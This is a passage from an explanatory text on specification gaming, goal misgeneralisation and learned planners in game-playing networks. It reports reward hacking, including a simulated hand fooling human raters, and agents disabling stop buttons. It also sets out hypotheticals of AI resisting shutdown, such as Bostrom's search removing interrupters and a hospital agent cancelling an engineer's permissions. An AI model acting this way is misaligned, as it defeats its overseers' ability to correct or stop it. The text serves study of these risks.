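*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports a collection of about 60 such cases. In one, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting and placing the block is hard, so the agent flipped it upside down, which also raised the bottom face and earned the reward.

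Krakovna and colleagues trace the boat's circling to reward shaping, which means paying an agent for steps along the way as well as for the final result. We can reproduce the problem on the grid. The Q-learning robot earns 1 for entering (4,2), and it wanders for a long time before it first gets there. Suppose the programmers try to help by paying a bonus of 0.2 each time it enters (3,1), the only gap in the wall. With a discount of 0.9, a robot that has just entered (3,1) and goes on to the goal collects

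0.2 + 0.9² × 1 = 1.01

A robot that keeps stepping off (3,1) and back on collects

0.2 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 1.05

So a robot that maximises its reward never reaches its destination. With a bonus below 0.19, it would finish the trip. The programmers can also keep the bonus and add a penalty for leaving the cell. If the robot gets 0.18 for stepping onto the cell and loses 0.2 for stepping off it one move later, the discount makes the two cancel, and the robot gains nothing by circling.

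A better learning algorithm can make this kind of failure more likely. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a weak algorithm may never find the loophole and so may stay closer to what the designers wanted. Having people judge the results instead of writing a formula doesn't always prevent the failure. One simulated hand, trained on human feedback to grasp an object, learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to have grasped the object.

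### When the reward is right

Now suppose the programmers remove the bonus, put a flag on the goal and let the robot's camera see where the flag is. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the flag, which is exactly what they want it to do. In training, the flag always stands at (4,2).

If the flag is at (4,2) throughout training, a robot that learns to go to the flag and one that learns to go to (4,2) take the same five steps and earn the same reward, so training favours neither. If somebody then moves the flag to (1,1), the flag-seeking robot reaches it in one step, while the other still travels efficiently to (4,2) and earns nothing.

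Langosco and colleagues produced this failure in neural networks trained on arcade-style games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It earns 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. The researchers trained it on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

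In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and measured the result on 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the levels, while a program that only ran and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50 per cent, so most of the coins the agent got were simply in its way. Armstrong and colleagues think the remaining difference comes from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is in view behind the agent. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agent with a policy that can't see the coin. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that policy did, so the coin may have attracted it slightly.

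Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In a second version, they trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. Choosing the gem was a mistake if the designers wanted the agent to follow shape rather than colour, but the training had not distinguished between the two.

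The cue can also be a means to the real goal. In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying.

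### How rare the telling cases can be

Moving the goal in even a few training levels can help. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. In the maze, they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, but the agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

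Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why a few training situations that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one may not be enough to teach an agent the right goal. Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so suppose it can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. If the distinguishing situations make up a share of training no larger than ε, training can still stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere.

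If the flag is at (1,1) on the grid on one trip in a hundred and at (4,2) on the others, the flag-seeking robot earns 0.660 on average and the cell-seeking robot earns 0.650. An engineer who looked only at these averages could easily mistake the difference for noise.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a remedy that trains on regret, which is the gap between the reward an agent gets in a situation and the most it could have got there. The cell-seeking robot has a regret of 0 when the flag is at (4,2) and 1 when it is at (1,1). A training program that looks for the situations with the most regret will therefore keep putting the flag at (1,1) until the robot goes there. The researchers prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret also stays within ε of the best reward after the flag moves. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind resisted goal misgeneralisation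 better than ordinary training did, but didn't always prevent it. The method also needs a simulator that can produce situations that expose the wrong goal, such as those where the flag has moved, and a reward that is still right in them.

Sometimes the agent's own actions create the new situation. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was sensible. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. Training on games of 100 steps fixed the problem.

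None of these experiments shows how often goal misgeneralisation happens by accident. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to display it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that some gap between a model and its objective is practically certain, because networks have limited size, data are finite and training stops early. This is hard to dispute, but a gap need not amount to a different goal. A robot that occasionally wastes a step is still going to the flag. The paper also concludes that strong optimisation of general-purpose systems would lead to a loss of control. That conclusion also requires that the systems benefit from preserving themselves and resisting correction, and a CoinRun agent can do neither.

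The two kinds of failure can also be hard to tell apart outside a game. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned to give informative answers to harmless questions and then did the same for harmful ones. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred such an answer, in which case the reward was wrong. To apply the test, someone has to know what score the behaviour would have received.

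### A language model and a useless key

A language model asked to cross a grid hasn't been trained on that grid's reward, but it may bring habits from elsewhere. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on grids written out as text. The model saw the whole grid and gave one move at a time, with instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The researchers used A* to find the optimal moves.

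In the first test, the model ran ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent on open grids to 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

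Then they added keys:

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key | Optimal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way, and the key opens it | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| No door, so the key is useless | 98.9% | 17.0% | 97.2% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% | 76.0% |
| The same two routes without the key | 75.5% | – | 74.3% |

The model handled the locked door almost perfectly. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

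Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions didn't fully suppress this association. If so, the model's behavior resembles that of the agent that collected too many keys. The instructions may also have contributed, because they explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the key must come before the door, even when the grid had no door.

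The paper reports 100 runs for each of the first two key tests and 100 pairs of runs for the test with two routes, but 98.9 per cent of 100 isn't a whole number, so some percentages seem to be based on fewer runs. In the grid without a door, fewer than three moves in a hundred were non-optimal, so the 75 per cent is based on a small number of moves. The drop in success from 75.5 to 71.4 per cent is about four runs in a hundred, which could easily be chance. The preference for the route with the key is better evidence, although the paper doesn't report how often the model took the same route when the key wasn't there.

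All the results come from one model on its low reasoning setting. With more reasoning, it failed to finish on large, dense grids even with 10,000 tokens (word fragments). The researchers also tested it on grids it could see only in part, but left those results out because it did so badly.

Arghal and colleagues warn against judging goals from behaviour alone. An agent may miss its goal because it navigates badly, and an agent with a harmful goal may behave well when that serves the goal. They therefore trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the contents of each grid cell from the model's internal activity. The best probes got about 70 to 75 per cent of cells right and usually placed the goal within two cells of its true position. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's bad moves would have been good ones on the map that the probe recovered. This suggests that many errors came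 from an imprecise internal map of the grid and not from a different goal. But when the goal lies diagonally across open space, two of the four moves are optimal, so some of the bad moves must have fitted the recovered map by chance.

The probes also don't prove that the model uses the information they recover. When the researchers replaced the model's activity at a single layer with its activity on a different grid, its move never changed in 456 attempts. Replacing the activity at all layers at once always changed the move.

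### A wrong destination in a planner

A planner can also be given the wrong destination. If a programmer types (1,3) instead of (4,2), A* finds the shortest route to (1,3). To an onlooker, a robot following that route might look no different from one that has learned the wrong goal. But the planner's destination is written in a line of the program, which the programmer can read and correct.

The cell-seeking robot has no line of code that states its goal. The goal is implicit in what the robot has learned about which move to make where, so an engineer has to infer it from the robot's behaviour. Several goals usually fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right, or to go to the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It kept going right in all 114 trials in which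 it reached the wall. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned something different from the part that chooses moves.

Looking inside the network helps to a limited extent. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a 3.5-million-parameter network from the maze experiments. During its training, the cheese had always been within a 5-by-5 area in the top right corner. They found that eleven of the 128 groups of internal values at one stage of the network tracked the position of the cheese. By raising a single value out of 32,768, they could often send the agent to a place they chose.

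This kind of edit is the closest equivalent to changing a planner's destination, but it only partly worked. The agent sometimes ignored the edited position, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent better than any edit, which suggests that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that Mini and colleagues didn't find. Even this partial success was with a small network, in a game where they already knew what to look for.

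The other option is to retrain the agent. Armstrong and colleagues had their agent explore 50 new levels without any reward and used its observations to form two guesses about what the reward had been for. A person picked the right guess, and after further training on it, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. Their method is proprietary, so others can't easily check the result. The person could also choose correctly only because one of the two guesses was right.

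### Goals or habits

One could object that these agents don't have goals at all, that the CoinRun agent just has a habit of moving right, and that calling this a wrong goal makes a simple failure sound sinister. Broersen's claim that a program's goals belong to the people who made it would also mean that the agents have no goals of their own. But the claim fits these agents badly, because nobody at any stage had the goal of running past the coin.

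Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour, which avoids part of the dispute. In their sense, an agent has a goal if it performs some task well in the new setting, even if nothing inside it represents the goal or amounts to a desire.

The choice of word still matters for prediction. Suppose a robot has memorised the sequence right, down, right, right, up. From (1,2), it reaches (4,2). From (1,3), it bumps into the wall twice and stops at (2,3). The cell-seeking robot, which has learned a good move for every cell, gets from (1,3) to (4,2) in six steps. If we know the cell-seeking robot's destination, we can predict where it will end up from any start. We have to trace every move to predict where the robot with the memorised sequence will stop.

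Langosco and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. They asked whether a path through a 20-by-20 grid is easier to explain by a destination or by a fixed rule that reacts to whatever lies directly ahead. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that paths leading reliably to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The researchers generated these paths with a script, so the result supports the measure but doesn't show what trained networks are like. They also concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

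Real networks can fall somewhere in between. Mini and colleagues tested their agent in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Predictions based on three distances, such as how far away the cheese was, were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting "cheese". The agent was more likely to go for nearby cheese. Describing it as simply seeking cheese, or simply seeking the corner, would often give wrong predictions of what it did next.

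The risk depends on how much of its competence an agent keeps in a new situation. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did little. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skilfully and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them. It did far worse than an agent moving at random.

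A habit can also do harm, as MCAS did by applying a fixed rule to readings from a faulty sensor, and it can defeat a stop button. The A2C agent that learned to press the button disabling its interruptions may only have had a habit of going that way. But a habit of pressing one button would not help an agent get around a new kind of switch. To do that, the agent would have to work out what the switch does, as a search program does by using its model. Some researchers have found signs of search inside trained networks.

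## Can a search process start acting on the outside world?

The A* search algorithm only returns a route, however large the map. Finding a similar search inside a neural network is worrying only if searching can lead a system to act on the outside world. Some people expect a strong enough search to lead to such action by itself.

### Solving a problem and steering the world

People use the word "optimiser" in two senses, as Skalse points out in *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019). It can mean a program that solves a formal problem, such as finding the largest value a formula can take. We can call such a program a "solver". The word can also mean a system whose actions reliably push its surroundings towards some outcome, which Skalse suggests calling "goal-directed".

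His example of a mere solver is a linear-program solver, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum within certain limits. Suppose a hospital robot can carry 4 crates, of which at most 3 may hold medicines, and a crate of medicines is worth 3 points and a crate of linen 2. The solver maximises 3m + 2l subject to m + l ≤ 4 and m ≤ 3, and returns m = 3 and l = 1. If someone then connects this output to the robot's wheels on the grid, with 1 for down, 2 for up, 3 for left and 4 for right, the robot bumps against the left edge and then moves down. It would receive the same two commands from any other cell and for any other destination. Someone could connect the two more cleverly, but the solver itself has no mechanism for steering a robot towards a destination.

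The opposite example is a simple learner that keeps a table, like the Q-learning robot. After training, it heads for the goal from any cell it has practised on, so it is goal-directed within the grid. But it doesn't search, because it only looks up the move with the highest entry.

| | Does not steer its surroundings | Steers its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Searches while it runs | A linear-program solver; A* printing a route | A* connected to a robot's wheels |
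| Does not search | A printed map | The trained Q-learning robot |

The same A* code appears twice in the top row, and only the wheels make the difference.

### Bostrom's argument about planning a search

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in his book *Superintelligence* that a program built only to find answers might start to behave like an agent. The passage that Skalse quotes contains roughly these steps:

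1. A program searches for a solution that meets its user's criterion.
2. If its methods are sophisticated enough, it also plans the search, including where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing resources.
3. It prefers plans that make it likely to find a solution in the time allowed.
4. More computers and fewer interruptions would make it more likely to find one.
5. So it may hit on a plan that begins with acquiring computers and removing the people who could interrupt it.

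Bostrom's conclusion resembles Omohundro's about the chess robot, but Bostrom starts from software that only has to return an answer, not from a robot that acts in the world.

Skalse objects that a step is missing. Steps 1 to 3 describe calculations inside a computer, and step 5 describes actions outside it. He knows of no good argument that a solver becomes goal-directed merely by getting stronger.

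A program can plan its own search without being able to plan actions in the outside world. Before it runs A* on a large map, a small program of this kind tries two heuristics and two tie-breaking rules on small maps, then picks the combination that expands the fewest states. This is planning in the sense of step 2, but the program has only four plans to choose from. Even with a billion settings, it could still have no plan that includes buying a computer. To get to step 5, the program would need plans that include actions in the outside world, a way to find out that those actions would help the search, and a way to carry them out. Bostrom's word "may" allows for all this, but the passage doesn't explain how it would happen.

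### Where the boundary leaks

Skalse expected some readers to reject the distinction between solvers and systems that optimise their surroundings. They might say that a computer is part of the world, so a solver is just a goal-directed system whose target lies inside the computer. A commenter on his post went further and argued that every solver also optimises its surroundings. On this view, a computer runs a physical process that matches the abstract algorithm only while the machine works as designed, which it can fail to do.

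In reply, Skalse compares a computer that solves very large linear programs very quickly with one that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The two are plainly different, and the first might even be the better solver. Another commenter added that any computer changes its surroundings by running, but a goal-directed system systematically brings about a particular state. A running computer warms the room, for example, but does not aim for a particular temperature.

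Skalse accepts that the distinction may not hold in particular cases and wants people to examine each one. The most specific example anyone proposed in the discussion involves a program that searches for faster programs. It runs each candidate, times it and keeps the quickest. One candidate might make the computer's circuits send radio signals to a nearby router, break into a bank account over the internet and order more hardware. If the hardware arrived soon enough, this candidate would have the shortest measured time.

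A candidate like that would already have to be good at breaking into computer systems, so this version is far-fetched. A more ordinary candidate finishes early because it takes processor time away from everything else on the machine. Both versions are possible because the search compares candidates by measured time. The commenter suggested replacing that measurement with a fixed formula that estimates the time. For example, the number of cells that A* expands is the same on any computer, however busy. Changing something outside the search can therefore improve a candidate's measured time but not its count.

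### Unlimited computing power, and a formula for the world

Strength alone does not turn a solver into an agent. A computer with unlimited computing power could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end, and its output would still be a chess move. It would never run short of time, so it would have no need to plan its search, and Bostrom's argument would stop at step 2.

The commenter who proposed the brute-force case noted an exception for problems where the computer might have to run an agent to score a solution. Suppose the task is to find the program that earns the most money in an hour of real trading. The computer has to run the candidates to score them. Some of them will be goal-directed, and the search connects them to the stock market for that hour.

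The other test gives a solver a formula that describes how the world works. Another commenter suggested a SAT solver, which takes a logical formula and looks for a way to make it true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The grid with the stop button fits into such a formula. If the robot has seven moves, 80 variables can record whether it is in each of the ten cells at each of eight moments, 28 can record which way it moves, and 8 can record whether the button is live. The formula then states these facts:

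- The robot starts at (1,2), and each move has its usual effect.
- Entering (1,3) disables the button.
- If the button is still live after three moves, a person presses it and the robot stays where it is.
- After seven moves, the robot is at (4,2).

Every solution begins with a move up to (1,3). The direct route takes five moves, so the robot has to disable the button within the first three. From (1,3) it needs six more moves to reach the goal, so it has to get there on its first move. The solver therefore returns a plan to disable the button, although it doesn't use any information about what the formula describes. A weak solver would return the same kind of plan as a strong one, because the plan follows from what the programmer wrote into the formula.

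A solver's strength does matter indirectly. No existing solver could handle a formula that described a hospital, let alone a country, so only a very strong one could make such a description dangerous. Another commenter argued that the most useful solvers will need descriptions of this kind. A program that looks for a cure for cancer does better if it can also predict side effects, costs and public reactions, and the more it can predict, the more likely it is to represent itself and the people who might turn it off. Skalse replied that he found it quite plausible that a system producing plans for the real world would behave like a goal-directed one, but he rejects the idea that any solver will do so once it is powerful enough.

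The commenter who proposed the SAT solver was less sure how to classify it if nobody carried out the plans it found, but thought it then seemed more like a mere solver.

### If people carry out the plan

Karnofsky (2012) proposed "tool AI", which would leave the last step to people, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the Singularity Institute was a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He complained that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent, and by "agent" he meant something that acts to maximise a quantity.

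Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps. It scores several routes and displays the best one, and a user who doesn't like it can change the settings or ignore it. On Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D. A tool then explains the result to the user, including the likely effects of A and the alternatives to it, while an agent carries out A. Programmers can choose to build a tool wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows, which Karnofsky thought was possible in nearly all modern software. Because a tool isn't programmed to get A done, it has no reason to deceive its user.

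Karnofsky answered three objections that people had put to him:

- A system that improves itself will become an agent. He replied that engineers could stop the process after a set number of rounds and take out a new tool.
- A tool has to collect data, which is already a way of acting. He replied that it can treat its existing data as fixed and recommend collecting more.
- People will build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories about how to make agents safe, so the remedy is to stop such people from launching them.

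Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, replied the same year that the display step is much harder than it looks for anything more advanced than a mapping program. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and its user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a program recommends a DNA sequence to produce a cure for cancer, there may be nobody who can check the claim. The user then has to trust the plan, and human review no longer filters out bad plans.

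Designers could make the program search for explanations that people understand, but then it is searching over ways to affect its user. Suppose a map program scores explanations by how soon the driver arrives. It would not mention a frightening mountain pass on the fastest road, because drivers who know about the pass take another route. If it instead scored explanations by how well the driver's expectations match the trip, it could score well by sending everyone into a traffic jam that lasts exactly 40 minutes every day, because the delay is predictable.

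Yudkowsky also denied that software usually advises people. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without anyone's permission. Trading programs place orders faster than anyone could approve them.

Karnofsky's proposal works for route planners because their display follows fixed rules and they have no model of how drivers react to it. But people are a weak check on plans they can't judge. In Scotland, for example, drivers followed Google Maps off a main road that was open. If the A* program prints a seven-step route that starts by going up and straight back down, a nurse can see that something is odd, but the same detour would be easy to miss in a plan with ten thousand steps.

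Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) describes a later idea related to tool AI: building many separate AI services instead of one general agent. The review argues that nobody needs a single program that both translates and plays Go, since Google Translate and AlphaGo do these separately. Foundation models have weakened that example, because companies now find it convenient to use one network for many tasks.

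### Training can change a solver from outside

Even if Skalse's argument is right, a training procedure can turn a solver into an agent. Evan Hubinger, who had recently written a paper with Skalse and others, agreed in a comment on Skalse's post that a solver generally won't turn itself into a goal-directed system. But he thought it very likely that training would often produce a solver early on and an agent later.

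Suppose a hospital trains a neural network to print short routes and scores them against the floor plan. The network is a solver, and nothing that happens in the corridors affects its score. Later the engineers connect it to the delivery robots and continue the training, scoring each route by whether the medicines arrived. Routes that pass nurses who tend to stop the robots get low scores, so training adjusts the network until its routes avoid those nurses. This happens because the engineers changed where the score came from and kept training the network, not because the network looked for a way out of its problem.

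This process can produce an agent that follows habits, like the Q-learning robot, or one that searches. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) is about the second possibility. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A* is an optimiser because it searches through routes and compares their costs. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching.

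By this definition, a training procedure is also an optimiser, since it searches for network weights that score well. The network it produces usually just computes an answer, but training might find weights that make the network run its own search, if that helps it score well. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", because it sits one level below the training procedure.

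The objective of a learned search can differ from the reward, which is a form of goal misgeneralisation. Hubinger and colleagues worry about this because a network that searches can find new ways to reach the wrong goal when its circumstances change. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. Skalse's examples support this caution, since the table-based learner steers without searching and the linear-program solver doesn't steer even though it searches.

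When the paper came out, nobody had a clear example of a network that had learned to search for ways to reach a goal. Researchers have since looked for one in networks that play games.

### A planner inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that learns the game from reward alone, with no model of the game or search procedure given to it. Before each move, the network passes information three times through three layers, which hold a set of numbers for every square of the board. It solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, as one would expect of a program that plans.

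Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network of this type. They trained probes to predict, from the network's activity at each square, which way the next box to leave that square would go and from which side the player would next step onto the square. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the network had computed something about its own future moves.

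Readings from across the board join up into routes. They seem to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network starts with an obvious route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. The evidence that the network evaluates its routes consists mostly of examples like these. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the readings became better predictions of its later moves.

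Bush and colleagues tested whether the network uses the plan by changing the plan. They built levels with a short and a long route to a solution, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the pattern that their probes associated with "never" at the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. When they did this to the player's own path, the network solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the layout, compared with 28 to 34 per cent with random patterns of similar size. When they tried to redirect a box, they succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 per cent with random patterns.

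Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how such a network builds its plan. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and a channel is a grid with one number for each square. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 store future moves. For example, a high number in one channel means that a box on that square will move right. When they erased the values these 59 channels carried over from the previous step, the network's solve rate dropped by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. By changing the channels for box and player movements, they could make the network take a different next step in 88.1 per cent of cases.

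The weights that connect these channels carry out the search. Some of them extend a route by one square in its current direction, and weaker ones make it turn. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, much as a hand-written search backs out of a dead end. When two routes compete for a box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. These connections also record which square each move leads to, so the network has learned parts of a model of the game without being given one. The researchers trained the network only on 10-by-10 boards, but they used their understanding of the mechanism to increase the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 so that it could solve a 40-by-40 level.

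Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimisers that act as agents do exist. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the numbers in the network's channels don't record how long a route is. The network usually picks the shorter of two routes only because the shorter one tends to connect box and target sooner. The researchers could make it take the longer one by interfering with this process. So the network's learned standard differs from the reward, although the difference is harmless.

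The evidence that the network learned to search is strong, but the evidence that it has its own objective is weaker. That claim depends on treating the strength of a route in the channels as a measure of value, and the researchers list ways in which it isn't one. Nothing in either study suggests a goal beyond the puzzle. The plans consist of pushes and steps on a board, as a hand-written planner's would. The difference for safety is that a programmer can list everything A* represents, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues had to work out what the network represents channel by channel, and 21 of the 96 channels remain unexplained.

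### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess engine built on AlphaZero's design. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed its tree search and asked whether the neural network looks ahead by itself. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't, since these probably need more than rules of thumb.

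The network processes the board as 64 squares, each with its own activity. For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position, for example by adding or removing a piece. They ran the network on the original position but replaced its activity at one square, in one layer, with its activity from the altered position. The square where the network would next move a piece, after the opponent's reply, mattered far more than expected. Replacing the activity there, in a layer two thirds of the way through, lowered the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent on average. Doing the same at the most important of the squares not directly involved lowered it only to about 37 per cent.

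The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the landing square of a future move back to the square of the first move. The connection is one of about 1.5 million such numbers, and setting it to zero did more damage than setting the other 4,095 in its group to zero. A probe identified the landing square of the future move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

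Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network follows one line of play, but not whether it compares several, which would make it a search. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports evidence that the network does consider several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks depends heavily on the position.

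A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move appears at an earlier layer but not in the final output. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found still worked in these positions, and a probe could decode the future move with up to 79 per cent accuracy.

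Most of these solutions begin with a sacrifice or another forcing move, but the network usually plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers bias it towards safe play. When they edited a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edit raised the network's success rate from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, although the network failed 129 puzzles that it had solved before. The edited network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had got right, so the edit seems to do more than stop the last layers from overriding a solution found earlier.

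Leela's network learns to imitate the choices of the tree search, and when the researchers ran that search on these puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. The reward was therefore right, by the test that separates a wrong reward from a wrongly learned goal. Yet it would be odd to say that the network had learned a goal other than winning, because in 97 per cent of the puzzles it estimated a better chance of winning from the correct move than from the move it chose. Its choice reflected a habit that is sensible in ordinary games rather than the result of its look-ahead.

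A network that contains a learned planner won't always act on its plans, so finding a planner doesn't prove that the network will pursue a goal resourcefully. A network that has behaved cautiously may still be able to find bolder plans, since a small change in one layer was enough to make the network act on many of them.

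## The conditions that make a goal-directed learner dangerous

The chess and Sokoban networks learned to plan, but neither can plan to stay switched on. So a system can both learn and search without threatening the people who run it. Whether a goal-directed learner could work against them depends on five other conditions:

1. Its model covers people and the system itself.
2. Its actions reach beyond the task.
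3. Its objective is about the state of the world, and nobody can read it off.
4. It has a long horizon, meaning that it gives weight to results far in the future.
5. It is capable enough to succeed.

The list covers the conditions for conflict between a system and its operators. Accidents can happen without them. For example, MCAS had no model of people and did not plan ahead, yet it brought down two aircraft.

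### Removing the conditions one at a time

Suppose a hospital puts a computer-using agent in charge of its delivery robots. Reward-based training has left the agent trying to make as many on-time deliveries as possible over the coming year. It reads staff email, writes code and can log in to the system that sets permissions. An engineer plans to stop all the robots for a week of repairs. With all five conditions in place, the agent may work out that it can prevent the stoppage by cancelling the engineer's permissions.

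If its model contained only corridors and robots, the agent could not form that plan. It might still learn to avoid engineers by trial and error, just as the learner on the grid found the detour without representing the stop button. But it would first have to go through real interruptions that reduced its reward. An agent whose model includes the engineer can plan to avoid an interruption before one has ever happened.

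Restricting the agent's actions can leave it with no means of preventing the stoppage, even if it predicts the stoppage perfectly. For example, the agent might only be able to output a list of deliveries, which a simple program checks before the robots move. The restriction is weaker if the agent writes free text that staff act on, because it can then reach the permissions system through them.

The third condition has two parts. The agent would gain nothing by cancelling the permissions if training had scored it only on how short its routes were on the floor plan. If its objective were about real deliveries, writing that objective in a line of code would not reduce its reason to cancel the permissions. The planner that disabled its stop button, for example, had a readable objective. A readable objective does help the engineers, who can look for the fault before they switch the system on and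 correct it afterwards.

An agent that counted only the next ten minutes of deliveries would leave the permissions alone if changing them took fifteen minutes. An agent too weak to change them might try a wrong password, leave a record of the attempt and lose its access. That failure would warn the hospital and give it some time, but the hospital would be safe only as long as the agent stayed weak.

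Here is how four systems compare:

| | Thermostat | A* in a route planner | AlphaZero | General computer-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of people and itself | None | None, only a map | None, only a board and rules | Broad, learned from human writing |
| Actions beyond the task | None, it switches the heating | None, it returns a route | None, it makes legal moves | Files, messages, websites, code |
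| Objective about the world that nobody can read off | About the world, but printed on the dial | Destination typed in by the user | Result of the game, set by programmers | Instructions, plus whatever training has added |
| Long horizon | None | To the end of the route | To the end of the game | Hours of work, and sometimes more |
| Capability | Enough for one room | Finds the best route on its map | Far above human, in three games | High in many fields, uneven in others |

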